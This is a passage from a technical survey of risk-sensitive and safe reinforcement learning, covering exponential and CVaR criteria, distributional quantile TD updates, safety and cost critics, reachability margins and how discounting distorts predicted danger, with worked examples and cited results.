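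Shen and colleagues prove that, under the usual conditions on exploration and step sizes, the values converge with probability one if u is strictly increasing and its slope stays between two fixed positive numbers. The κ rule meets the slope condition because its slopes are 1 − κ and 1 + κ. An exponential function does not, because its slope can become arbitrarily large or small, so Shen and colleagues suggest cutting such functions off at extreme errors.

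Shen and colleagues developed the method partly to model people. Thirty volunteers played 80 rounds of an investment game, choosing three times per round how many euros to put into a stock. The strategy with the highest expected return required risky investments, and 17 volunteers mostly followed it. Six mostly followed the most cautious path, which lost money on average. The researchers compared models using a score that penalises extra parameters. Applying a utility function to the TD error improved the score by about 500 points over ordinary Q-learning, while applying one to the reward improved it by only 23.

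The fitted functions would make poor safety rules. For most volunteers, the curve flattened out for large negative errors, so a surprise ten times as bad had less than ten times the effect. A designer who wants an agent to avoid disasters needs a curve that gets steeper as the errors become more negative.

### Exponential criteria

The most studied function of that shape is the exponential. For a random return X, the entropic risk measure with risk level β > 0 is:

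−(1/β) log E[ exp(−βX) ]

As β approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary expected return, and as β grows, it approaches the worst possible outcome. The +10/-50 gamble is worth about 2.1 at β = 0.01, -0.4 at β = 0.02 and -27 at β = 0.1. Unlike κ, β gives outcomes extra weight according to their size.

*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions in the starting state. The safe action gives a reward of 0 and changes nothing. The risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of sending the agent to a state where it loses 10 points at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, that state has a value of -100. Ordinary Q-learning values the risky action at 0.917 and the safe one at 0.826, so the agent takes the risk. Under the paper's exponential criterion, with a risk parameter of 0.1, the risky action is worth -47.59 and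 the safe one 0. The κ rule at κ = 0.5 would also favor the safe action, but it would value the risky one at only about -1.6.

This criterion is difficult for TD learning because it takes the logarithm of an expectation. A single transition gives an unbiased sample of exp(−βX), but the logarithm of that sample is not an unbiased estimate of the logarithm of the average. In 1998, Neuneier and Mihatsch thought it was impossible to build a model-free algorithm for exponential utility, and gave this as a reason for their own approach. Researchers have since found several ways to learn exponential values from samples.

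Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the entropic value minimises a certain exponential loss. A small step down the slope of that loss requires only one transition and no logarithm:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) − η [ exp(−βδ) − 1 ]

With u(δ) = 1 − exp(−βδ), Shen and colleagues' update changes the estimate by ηu(δ), where η is the step size and δ is the Q-learning error without discounting. A good surprise never raises the estimate by more than η, however large it is. At β = 0.1, an error of +10 raises the estimate by 0.63η, while an error of −50 lowers it by 147η.

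Su and colleagues designed the method for tasks that end and have no discounting of later rewards. They prove that the values converge with probability one if every policy eventually reaches the end of the task, the usual conditions on exploration and step sizes hold, and the TD errors stay within fixed bounds. These bounds limit the slope of the exponential. If an error leaves them, the algorithm returns minus infinity.

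The entropic value can be infinite even when the expected total reward is finite. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and ends the task with probability 0.1. The expected total reward is −10, but very long episodes are possible, and the exponential weights them so heavily that the entropic value is minus infinity once β reaches about 0.105. A designer therefore can't simply choose a very large β to be safe.

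Since β is hard to interpret, Su and colleagues also optimise a measure called entropic value-at-risk. It has a level between 0 and 1, where 1 means the ordinary average and lower levels put more weight on the worst outcomes. Their algorithm learns values for a range of β and selects the best for the chosen level.

They tested this in a version of cliff walking where the agent moves in the intended direction 91% of the time. At level 0.2, the estimates approached the values from an exact planning method after about 20,000 samples. In 48,000 simulated episodes, the policy for level 0.2 had an average return of 1.92 and always finished above 0, while the less cautious policy for level 0.6 averaged -0.074. The learning run for level 0.6 had probably not found the best policy. Entropic value-at-risk can never exceed the average return, so the policy reported as optimal for level 0.6 scores below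 0 at that level, while the more cautious policy scores above 0 because all its returns were positive. The results support the method at level 0.2 but don't show how much average return the agent loses by being more cautious.

Thoppe and colleagues handle discounted tasks with two estimates that learn at different speeds. A fast one, g, tracks the average of the exponential, and a slow one, Q, moves toward its logarithm:

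g(s, a) ← g(s, a) + b [ exp(−(θ/γ) r − θ max Q(s′, a′)) − g(s, a) ]

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ −(γ/θ) log g(s, a) − Q(s, a) ]

Here θ is the risk parameter, and the step size b shrinks more slowly than α, so that g keeps up with changes in Q. The estimates provably converge with probability one when values are stored in a table, assuming that the agent's behaviour would settle quickly into a stable pattern of visits to states and actions if the estimates were held fixed.

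Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler update with only one estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + 2α δ / (1 + exp(−βδ))

In their notation, a negative β means caution. The fraction then gives large bad surprises almost twice the normal weight and large good surprises almost none. They wanted the estimate to settle at the free energy, which is the entropic value with the sign of β reversed. They prove that it does if the TD targets are independent draws from a normal distribution, in which case it equals the mean plus β/2 times the variance.

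For other distributions, the rule still makes the estimates cautious, but not by the intended amount. In their test with uniformly distributed data, the estimates missed the true free energy, although they still rose with β. On the +10/-50 gamble with β = -0.1, the free energy is about -27, but the rule settles at about -47, close to the worst case. Shen and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this rule either, because beyond a certain size, a larger good surprise raises the estimate less than a smaller one does.

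### Dynamic risk measures

Another approach starts from a general measure of risk and derives the TD update from it. Köse and Ruszczyński (2021), in *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods with Markov Risk Measures*, work with costs instead of rewards, so high values are bad. For a fixed policy, they replace the expectation in the Bellman equation with a risk mapping σ:

V(s) = c(s) + γ σ(V(s′))

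Here c(s) is the immediate cost. One choice of σ is the mean plus a multiple m, between 0 and 1, of the average amount by which the next value exceeds the mean:

σ(V(s′)) = E[V(s′)] + m E[ max(0, V(s′) − E[V(s′)]) ]

Only worse-than-average outcomes add to the risk. Converted back to rewards, the +10/-50 gamble is worth 4 − 5.4m, so the agent refuses it when m is above about 0.74. Even at m = 1 the value is only -1.4, so this method is much less cautious than using κ near 1.

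The TD error is then c(s) + γσ̃ − V(s), where σ̃ is the risk estimated from sampled transitions. *Risk-Averse Control of Markov Systems with Value Function Learning* (2023) describes a version that applies the risk measure to a small batch of possible next states, for example two. A simulator can easily produce two next states from the same starting state, but a physical robot usually gets only one.

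Köse and Ruszczyński prove convergence with probability one when the value function is a weighted sum of features, a simple form of function approximation. The states must keep recurring under the policy, and caution has to be limited. They define a distortion coefficient D as the largest proportion by which σ can raise or lower any transition probability, and show that the equation has a unique solution if:

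γ √(1 + D) < 1

At γ = 0.9 this condition allows distortions of up to about 23%, and at γ = 0.99 only about 2%. For comparison, the κ rule at κ = 0.5 raises the gamble's chance of loss from 10% to 25%, a distortion of 150%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a more cautious learner might still converge. But the proof allows the least caution when the agent must look far ahead, which is when a distant danger matters most.

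### Risk at each step and risk of the whole return

Most of these methods apply caution at every step. The agent values the last step cautiously, treats that value as the outcome of the step before, and values that step cautiously too. This differs from measuring the risk of the total return once.

Suppose the agent must accept or refuse 100 of the +10/-50 gambles as a package, with no discounting. At κ = 0.5 each gamble is worth -5, so the package is worth -500 and the agent refuses. But the expected total is +400, and accepting would give the agent about a 98% chance of a net gain, because good and bad luck largely cancel over 100 gambles. Applying the same weights just once, to the total, gives the package a value of about +320. Köse and Ruszczyński warn of a similar effect in their method, where a large risk premium at each period can overstate the total risk.

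The value also depends on whether the agent finds out the outcome all at once or in stages. Suppose the agent first has a 0.8 probability of winning 10 immediately and a 0.2 probability of entering a state from which it wins 10 or loses 50 with equal chances. The overall odds are the same as before, but at κ = 0.5 the intermediate state is worth -35, and the gamble is worth about -9.3 instead of -5.

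The difference is much smaller when a failure ends the episode. If each of 100 steps carries a 0.1% chance of a fatal fall, the chance of falling during the episode is 9.5%. With no other rewards or penalties, caution at κ = 0.5 has the same effect as raising that chance to 26% when applied at each step, or to 24% when applied to the episode as a whole. Step-by-step caution therefore seems more reasonable for preventing falls than for tasks such as trading, where many small gains and losses offset each other.

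Time consistency is also a good argument for measuring risk step by step. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) treats this property as fundamental. It means that if two plans have the same immediate cost and one will be no riskier than the other from the next step onward, that plan should be no riskier today. Köse and Ruszczyński explain that this requirement, together with a few other basic assumptions, means risk must be measured step by step. A criterion for the whole return, such as the average over the worst 10% of outcomes, can violate the requirement, so a plan that looked best at the start may no longer look best halfway through.

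Without discounting, the entropic measure avoids this conflict. Applying it at each step gives exactly the entropic value of the total, so splitting the gamble into two stages doesn't change its value. But this doesn't make long sequences look safer. At β = 0.02, the package of 100 gambles is worth 100 times the value of a single gamble, or about -43, so the agent still refuses it.

With discounting, the two calculations differ again. Thoppe and colleagues apply the same risk parameter at every step and distinguish this from optimising the exponential utility of the whole discounted return. Optimising that utility can require a policy that changes with time, because the same loss counts for less when it comes later.

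### When a bad surprise is only a bad estimate

A negative TD error can mean that something dangerous happened, that the old estimate was too high, or that the next state's estimate is too low, and the agent can't tell which from one error. (Methods that use the size of the error to guide exploration have the same problem.) Early in learning, most estimates are wrong, so the agent may give extra weight to its own mistakes.

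The extra weight helps when the old estimate was too high. In the corridor that ends in a pit, the first fall lowered the value of the last square from 0 to -50 with a step size of 0.5. With κ = 0.5, the same fall lowers it to -75, so the agent learns about the pit faster.

The opposite mistake, undervaluing a harmless action, takes longer to correct. Suppose the action leads to a state worth 0, but the agent currently estimates that state at -50. With a step size of 0.1 and κ = 0.5, one update lowers the action's value from 0 to -7.5, compared with -5 under the ordinary rule. Even if the agent then corrects the next state's estimate to 0, each further try closes 5% of the remaining gap instead of 10%. Recovering 90% of the lost value takes about 45 tries instead of 22, and at κ = 0.9 it takes about 230.

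The convergence proofs assume that the agent keeps making those tries, but a cautious agent rarely takes an action that it has wrongly learned to avoid, so the tries can take a long time. If it takes the action on 2.5% of its visits to a state, as the cliff-walking agent does with each non-greedy action, 45 tries take about 1,800 visits.

Delétang and colleagues describe a related problem with their rule. After an unlucky starting estimate, most errors can fall where the weight is close to zero, so learning almost stops. They suggest setting a minimum weight, especially for the first few updates. A designer could also start with κ = 0 and raise it as the estimates improve, but the agent would then be least cautious at the start, before it has learned where the dangers are.

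## Learning the whole range of possible returns

The risk-sensitive updates store one number per action, with the designer's chosen degree of caution already built in. A value of -5 could mean a certain small loss or a small chance of a large one, and the agent can't tell which from the number alone. Distributional TD learning instead estimates the whole distribution of returns, meaning the possible returns from an action and how likely each one is. From that distribution the agent can compute the average, the worst case or anything in between.

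### A target made of many returns

The Bellman equation relates average returns. Distributional TD learning uses the same relation but keeps the returns as random quantities:

Z(s, a) = r + γ Z(s′, a′)

Here Z is the random return, and the equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution. For example, if the reward is -1, γ is 0.9, and the return from the next state is either 10 or -50, then the target distribution contains 8 and -46, with the same probabilities as 10 and -50 respectively.

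An agent that optimizes only its worst 10% of returns still has to learn about more than that 10%. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a dangerous state or a safe one. The worst 10% of the action's returns are then the worst 20% of the returns from the dangerous state, so knowing the worst 10% for each state isn't enough. Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues (2012) note in *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* that a single quantile (the return that a given share of outcomes falls below) has no Bellman equation except at the two extremes.

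### The quantile update

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, represent the distribution by N numbers, each standing for an equal share of the outcomes. With N = 10, the lowest number estimates the return that 5% of outcomes fall below, the next one the return that 15% fall below, and so on up to 95%. Write θ for one of these estimates and τ (tau) for its fraction. When a new target arrives, the estimate moves like this:

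θ ← θ + α τ if the target is above θ

θ ← θ − α (1 − τ) if the target is below θ

The estimate stops drifting when the upward and downward moves cancel on average, which happens when a share τ of the targets lies below it. (The weights are easy to swap. Dabney and colleagues' formula has them right, but the sentence introducing it has them backwards. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) gives them correctly.)

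In the earlier +10/-50 gamble, suppose ten estimates start at 0 with a step size of 1. A win moves the lowest estimate up by 0.05, and a loss moves it down by 0.95. Ten typical tries contain nine wins and one loss, so this estimate falls by 0.5 every ten tries and reaches -50 after about 1,000. The second-lowest estimate moves up by 0.15 after a win and down by 0.85 after a loss, so it rises by 0.5 every ten tries and reaches 10 after about 200. The other eight also end near 10. The average of all ten is then (-50 + 9 × 10)/10 = 4, the expected return.

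In a longer task, the next state has its own N estimates, and each estimate θ′ gives a target r + γθ′. The agent compares each current estimate with all N targets and averages the resulting adjustments.

This update depends only on the direction of the error, so a loss of 50,000 moves an estimate no further than a loss of 50. This limits the effect of extreme samples but makes the estimates slow to reach a distant value. Dabney and colleagues also use a smoothed version, in which small errors cause proportionally small moves. For a fixed policy, they prove that each exact distributional update shrinks the largest gap between corresponding quantiles of any two candidate distributions to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates approach a single answer.

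That answer can still leave out a disaster. With four estimates instead of ten, the lowest one targets the 12.5th percentile of returns, which is above the 10% chance of losing. All four then settle at 10, so even their average leaves out the loss of 50. In a one-step gamble, N estimates miss any loss whose probability is below 1/(2N).

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over a stated worst share of outcomes. The worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes are all losses, so its CVaR at 10% is -50. The worst 20% consist of the losses and an equal share of wins, which average -20. For the worst half, the calculation is:

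[0.1 × (-50) + 0.4 × 10] / 0.5 = -2

For any share q of at least 10%, the result is 10 − 6/q:

| Worst share considered | CVaR of the gamble |
|---|---|
| 10% | -50 |
| 20% | -20 |
| 40% | -5 |
| 50% | -2 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 100% | 4 |

An agent that can refuse and get 0 therefore refuses whenever the share is under 60%. At a share of 40%, CVaR is -5, the same value the κ rule gives with κ = 0.5. An agent with ten quantile estimates computes these CVaR values by averaging the lowest one, two, four and so on.

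The share q also limits how much extra weight CVaR gives a rare disaster. If the disaster's probability is below q, CVaR multiplies that probability by 1/q. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 points, with no loss otherwise, has a CVaR of -10 at q = 10% and -100 at q = 1%.

### From return densities to distributions of cost

Early methods assumed a shape for the distribution and learned its parameters. Morimura and colleagues first presented theirs in 2010. In its simplest form, the return has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean follows the ordinary TD update, with a step size of α/γ, and the spread has an update of its own:

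σ ← σ + (α/γ) [ δ² + γ²σ′² − σ² ] / (2σ)

Here δ is the TD error and σ′ is the spread at the next state. The spread grows if the TD errors are large or if the spread at the next state is large. The agent then prefers actions with a high estimated quantile, such as the 10% quantile.

Morimura and colleagues tested this on a small cliff-walking grid where the agent moves as intended 70% of the time and the penalty for a fall varies around an average of 10. The policy from ordinary Q-learning had an average return of 12.75, but its 1% quantile was -13.58, meaning that 1% of runs had a lower return. When their method assumed a normal distribution and targeted the 10% quantile, the average was 10.00 and the 1% quantile was 2.50. Heger's worst-case update had an average return of about zero. The results depended heavily on the assumed distribution. With the same target but a symmetric Laplace distribution,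 which has fatter tails, the 1% quantile was -19.56, worse than for ordinary Q-learning.

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) also learned a distribution of returns and computed CVaR from it by formula, without running many extra episodes. Its networks take the desired level of risk as an input, so the designer can change the agent's caution after training.

At Delft University of Technology, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) estimated the distribution of cost instead of reward in *WCSAC*. Their agent has a cost critic, a value function that predicts the sum of future penalties for unsafe behaviour separately from the reward. An ordinary cost critic predicts only the average, and a policy can keep its average cost under a limit but still exceed the limit in a large share of episodes. *WCSAC* therefore limits the CVaR of the cost, which here is the average over the share of outcomes with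 the highest costs. A Lagrange multiplier raises the weight on cost while the estimated CVaR is over the limit.

*Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) compares two such critics. One learns a mean and a variance by TD and assumes a normal distribution, so the CVaR for the worst 10% of costs is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. For rewards, the standard deviations are subtracted instead. This estimate can be badly wrong. The +10/-50 gamble has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 18, so the formula gives about -28 for the worst 10%, when the correct value is -50. For the worst half it gives about -10 instead of -2, which is too cautious.

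The other critic learns quantiles with the network design from *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The network takes the fraction τ as an input, so it can estimate any quantile. The agent averages a random sample of the quantiles in the tail.

Yang and colleagues tested both critics on three simulated robot tasks in which each unsafe interaction adds a cost of 1. They trained ten agents per method and ran 1,000 test episodes. Each cell below shows the average reward, then the average cost over the worst half of episodes.

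| Critic and limit | StaticEnv (limit 8) | PointGoal (limit 25) | CarButton (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost limit | 0.87 / 19.1 | 28.85 / 71.6 | 21.36 / 247.1 |
| Normal critic, limit on average cost | 0.75 / 13.4 | 23.08 / 61.2 | 11.45 / 80.9 |
| Normal critic, limit on worst half | 0.66 / 7.3 | 19.50 / 38.3 | 7.06 / 63.0 |
| Quantile critic, limit on average cost | 0.46 / 9.6 | 15.46 / 28.7 | 1.40 / 32.3 |
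| Quantile critic, limit on worst half | 0.40 / 7.2 | 9.23 / 22.6 | 0.64 / 20.1 |

Only the quantile critic with a limit on the worst half kept that half under the limit in all three tasks. In CarButton, the hardest task, its agent earned 3% of the reward an unconstrained agent earned, so it was safe largely because it did very little.

The quantile critic improved safety even without extra caution about the tail. With a limit on average cost, agents using it met the limit in every task, while those using the normal critic had average costs of 40.4 in PointGoal and 65.0 in CarButton. Yang and colleagues think the normal critic's estimates settled below the limit while the real costs were still above it, so the agent stopped becoming safer. They also warn that their method can't ensure safety during training.

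*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) extended risk-averse limits to several kinds of cost at once, using a TD(λ) version of the target distribution. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) trains an agent to imitate its own high-reward, low-cost runs, and reports better results than Yang's method under a limit on the worst half of outcomes. The method selects those runs with the normal-distribution formula, so a learned distribution may not always be necessary.

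### A quantile method with a penalty for violations

A separate cost critic means another network to train. Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, try to do without one. Their agent is a form of deep Q-learning with 32 quantile estimates per action, written in terms of costs to minimise. Each stored transition also records a violation cost, which is above zero if the robot hit an obstacle or crossed a restricted area. The training loss has two parts:

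loss = (1 − w) × quantile loss + w × risk penalty

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and the penalty depends on the squared difference between the CVaR of the violation costs and a threshold. The program computes this CVaR from a batch of recorded violation costs, not from the learned quantiles. It first smooths the recorded costs using kernel density estimation, which replaces each one with a small bell curve. The quantiles describe the cost of the navigation task, and the agent still selects actions by their average.

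Enwerem and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-wheeled robot that has to reach as many goals as possible in 1,000 steps. The program places ten obstacles, ten restricted areas and the goal at random in each episode. They compared plain quantile learning, a version that penalises the average violation cost, and the CVaR version at two levels, the worst 10% and the worst 5%. They tested each for 100 episodes.

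| Method | Goals reached | Average violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile learning | 239 | 0.05 |
| Penalty on average violation cost | 329 | 0.06 |
| Penalty on CVaR, worst 10% | 448 | 0.05 |
| Penalty on CVaR, worst 5% | 448 | 0.05 |

The CVaR versions reached 87% more goals than plain quantile learning and 36% more than the version with a penalty on the average. The paper's text gives 37.66% for one of these gains, but that is the difference between the two baselines (329 versus 239). The abstract also claims fewer collisions, but the average violation cost was no lower than for plain quantile learning, so the results don't show that the robot was safer.

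It isn't clear why the penalty helped. In the published formula it depends only on recorded costs, which don't change with the network's parameters, so the penalty by itself has zero gradient with respect to them. The identical results for the two levels of caution add to this doubt. Someone would need to repeat the experiment, counting collisions separately, before a designer could rely on it.

### How few samples describe the tail

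If an agent fails in 1 episode out of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that its first 1,000 episodes contain no failures. After 10,000 episodes it will have seen about ten failures, give or take three, so its estimate of the failure rate can easily be off by a third. It also has only those ten or so episodes from which to learn how bad a failure is.

Small batches make this worse. Enwerem and colleagues train on batches of 128 transitions, so the worst 5% of a batch is about six recorded costs. They found that such batches can have so few extreme costs that the upper quantiles almost equal the mean, so they smooth the data. Smoothing fills the gaps between recorded costs, but it can't add a kind of accident the robot has never had.

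The number of quantiles also limits how rare a loss the estimates can capture. In a single decision, 32 estimates miss a loss whose probability is below about 1.6%, and capturing a 1 in 1,000 loss takes more than 500. A network that accepts any fraction τ avoids this fixed limit, but if training draws τ at random, only one draw in 1,000, on average, falls in the part of the distribution that contains that loss.

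Dabney and colleagues stress that a learned distribution describes the randomness of the environment, not the uncertainty in the agent's estimates. If the agent has never fallen, its distribution may be narrow and include only safe outcomes, even if a fall is possible.

### Plans that look wrong halfway through

Even with perfect estimates, maximizing CVaR can lead to different choices at different times. Suppose an agent first receives either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and then accepts or refuses the +10/-50 gamble. It aims to maximize CVaR over the worst half of its total returns.

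At the start, the worst half is exactly the runs in which the agent receives nothing, because a run that starts with 100 ends with at least 50. Accepting the gamble in those runs gives an average of 4 and refusing gives 0, so the best plan is to accept. But if the agent has received nothing and then recalculates the CVaR for the worst half of what lies ahead, the gamble is worth -2, so it refuses.

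An agent can stick to the original plan by keeping track of how its rewards so far compare with a threshold. Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, start from a standard way of rewriting CVaR:

q × CVaR = max over η of { qη − E[ max(0, η − R) ] }

R is the total return and η (eta) is the threshold. Once η is fixed, the agent only has to minimise the average amount by which R falls short of η, which is an ordinary expected value. The agent subtracts each reward from η as it arrives and adds the remainder, the residual budget y, to the state. Kim and Min cite a 2011 proof by Bäuerle and Ott that a policy needs no other information about the past.

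In the example, η = 50 is one of the best thresholds. If the agent receives nothing, its residual budget is still 50. The expected shortfall is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 46 if it accepts the gamble and 50 if it refuses, so it accepts, as planned.

If the agent has received 100, its budget is -50 and neither choice can cause a shortfall, so it has no reason to avoid losing 50. This is reasonable for an investor, but if losing 50 represents a robot's collision, early success can offset a later crash. Yang and colleagues prevent this by keeping cost separate from reward.

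### Learning from successes as well as failures

An agent that maximises CVaR at 10% gains nothing by improving the other 90% of its episodes. Two policies that lose 50 on average in their worst tenth of episodes have the same CVaR, even if one earns an average of 10 in the rest and the other earns 100. The agent can therefore settle on an overly cautious policy and never learn from the episodes that went well, a problem known as blindness to success.

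The data shrink too. With a fixed threshold, the only signal in an episode is the final shortfall, which is zero in about 90% of episodes when q is 10%. Kim and Min replace this single delayed signal with two functions that the agent can learn by TD. The predictive tail probability g(s, y, a) is the probability that the remaining return is no more than the budget y. The predictive tail value f(s, y, a) is the expected remaining return, with every outcome above y counted as 0. Each has its own recursion:

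g(s, y, a) = E[ g(s′, y − r, a′) ]

f(s, y, a) = E[ f(s′, y − r, a′) + r × g(s′, y − r, a′) ]

The second equation resembles the ordinary Bellman equation, except that it multiplies each reward by the probability that the episode will end in the tail. The agent can therefore learn from a reward as soon as it arrives. The agent picks the action with the highest f − g × y, which is the negative of the expected shortfall. With a budget of 0, the gamble has g = 0.1 and f = −5 and scores −5, while refusing scores 0. With a budget of 50, the gamble scores 4 − 50 = −46 and refusing scores −50, as in the two-stage example.

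The agent updates both functions for a grid of possible thresholds after each batch, so it learns about many levels of risk from each transition. It also explores those levels by drawing its starting budget at random around the current best η. If the budget is higher than any possible return, the agent counts every outcome and maximises the average return. Occasional high budgets therefore lead it to try bolder behaviour and learn from success. The random variation shrinks to zero during training.

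Kim and Min tested the method on two small tasks, with CVaR at 10% as the goal. In a short decision tree, the policy with the best average return had a CVaR of 1.96. Their method reached 2.45, close to the optimum of 2.50. An earlier CVaR version of Q-learning was unstable and ended with a worse policy. The optimal policy takes the safe option at the first choice only if the first reward is -0.2 or less, so an agent that chooses actions from the state alone could not follow it.

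The other task was an 8-by-10 grid where the agent moves in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The reward is about 50 for reaching the goal, about -50 for hitting an obstacle, and -1 for every other step. The CVaR improved from -58.37 under the risk-neutral policy to -55.84, and the optimum was -53.34. Since one collision already gives about -50, nearly all of the worst tenth of episodes probably end in collisions, even under the optimal policy. If so, the CVaR could have improved because the agent took fewer steps before colliding rather than colliding less often.

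Random budgets alone did not overcome blindness to success. On the grid, agents whose value estimates started at zero failed to find the good path with or without random budgets. Agents succeeded only after pretraining on runs from a risk-neutral policy, and random budgets then made learning faster and more consistent. Kim and Min stored the values in tables in both tests and left deep networks to future work.

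## A second value function that predicts failure

In the earlier example, one crossing of the ledge in ten ends in a fall. Raising the value of the safe ground from 20 to 120 would raise the ledge's value from 8 to 98 without making the ledge any less dangerous. A full distribution of returns would reveal the risk, but a large reward earlier in the episode could still offset the penalty for a crash.

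Many safe reinforcement learning agents therefore learn a second value function, called a safety critic, that predicts failure separately from reward. The critic estimates a 0.1 probability of failure from the ledge, regardless of the reward beyond it. To train the critic, the designer has to specify which states count as failures, but doesn't have to choose a penalty for falling. The critic can also have its own discount factor, so the agent can look further ahead for danger than for reward.

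The drawback is that the agent has to train another network, usually from very few failures. The critic also doesn't predict whether the agent will complete its task. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) note in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* that a robot can typically stay safe by never moving, so safety alone isn't enough to complete a task.

### Cost, probability and margin

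TD methods for danger differ mainly in what they predict. A cost critic predicts the sum of future costs, such as 1 for every step in contact with an obstacle. Its target is the ordinary TD target with the cost c in place of the reward:

c + γ C(s′)

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that a limit on expected total cost satisfies the safety constraint only on average. Yang and colleagues limited the CVaR of the cost instead for the same reason.

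A safety critic predicts the probability of failure, using this target:

1 if s is a failure state, otherwise γ F(s′)

Without discounting, F(s) is the probability that the agent ever enters a failure state. Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki learned a risk value of this kind in 2005, and the 2020 algorithm SQRL uses a discounted version to limit exploration.

An agent can also predict the worst safety margin on the path ahead. This idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that finds the states from which a controller can avoid failure forever. The designer supplies a margin function g(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in failure states. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, gives the standard equation:

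M(s) = min{ g(s), max M(s′) }

The maximum is over the agent's actions. If the agent acts as safely as it can, its worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst future margin. A positive value means the agent can stay out of failure forever, and the size of the value is how much room it has to spare.

Standard solvers compute M on a grid over the state space, which limits them to about five continuous state variables, according to Hsu and colleagues. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, made the problem suitable for TD learning by adding a discount. The resulting target, which Hsu and colleagues restate for deep Q-learning, is:

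(1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max M(s′) }

Here γ acts as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ it ends immediately, and only the current margin counts. Fisac and colleagues checked the learned values against analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

The table compares the three quantities, without discounting, for four trips past an obstacle:

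| Trip | Total cost | Failure | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 2 metres away | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Passes 0.1 metres away | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Clips the obstacle for one step | 1 | 1 | -0.1 |
| Scrapes along it for ten steps | 10 | 1 | -0.1 |

Only the cost reflects how long the contact lasted. The margin is the only signal that separates a near miss from a wide pass, so the agent can learn from safe trips too, whereas it can't learn the cost and failure estimates until the first collision. But a margin function is harder to write for some dangers than for others. For example, the distance to a medical complication is harder to define than the distance to a wall.

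The margin is also a poor quantity to average. Suppose the worst margin ahead is 2 metres with probability 0.9 and -1 metre with probability 0.1. The average is 1.7 metres, well above zero even though the path has a 10% chance of a collision. Hamilton-Jacobi methods usually avoid this by treating random disturbances as if an opponent always chose the worst one, which gives a margin of -1 metre.

The quantities may also describe different policies. M describes the safest policy available, while a cost or failure critic usually describes the policy the agent is following. If a car with working brakes is heading for a wall, M is positive because the car could stop. But if the agent's policy never brakes, its probability of failure is 1.

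### What discounting does to a predicted danger

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing at every step. Eventual failure is certain, and the probability of failing within 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. All the agent's states are equally dangerous until it fails, so they share one value:

F = γ (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × F)

F = 0.01γ / (1 − 0.99γ)

The critic's estimate therefore depends heavily on the discount factor:

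| γ | Estimated danger |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 |

If γ is the probability that the episode continues at each step, an episode that ends before the agent fails counts as a survival. At γ = 0.9, episodes last ten steps on average, so most end before a failure. The estimate of 0.08 is correct for these imaginary short episodes, but it is far too low for a robot that has to work all day. A cost critic has the same problem. If each failure adds a cost of 1 and the agent continues afterwards, the expected discounted cost is 1 at γ = 0.99 and 0.1 at γ = 0.9, while the undiscounted total grows without limit.

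Discounting also combines how likely a failure is and how soon it will happen into one number. At γ = 0.9, a certain crash 22 steps away has a value of 0.098, while an 11% chance of crashing on the next step, with no danger afterwards, has a value of 0.099. These values are so close that no practical threshold for when the agent reacts will separate the two cases, even if the designer trains the critic to overestimate danger.

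With the safety margin, the discount can even change the sign. Suppose a car without brakes moves one metre closer to a wall at each step, and hitting the wall has a margin of -1. The true worst margin is -1 at every distance, because the crash is certain. The discounted values are:

| Distance to the wall | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | -0.80 | -0.98 |
| 2 metres | -0.52 | -0.95 |
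| 3 metres | -0.17 | -0.91 |
| 4 metres | 0.25 | -0.86 |

At γ = 0.9, the car seems safe from four metres away, even though it can no longer avoid failure. Raising γ to 0.99 moves the start of this error to 14 metres.

Raising γ toward 1 removes these errors but makes learning harder. When γ is below 1, the update is a contraction. It shrinks the gap between any two candidate value functions, so repeated updates lead to a single answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *λ-Reachability* that γ therefore controls both stability and accuracy, and that improving one harms the other. A common compromise is to start with a low γ and raise it during training.

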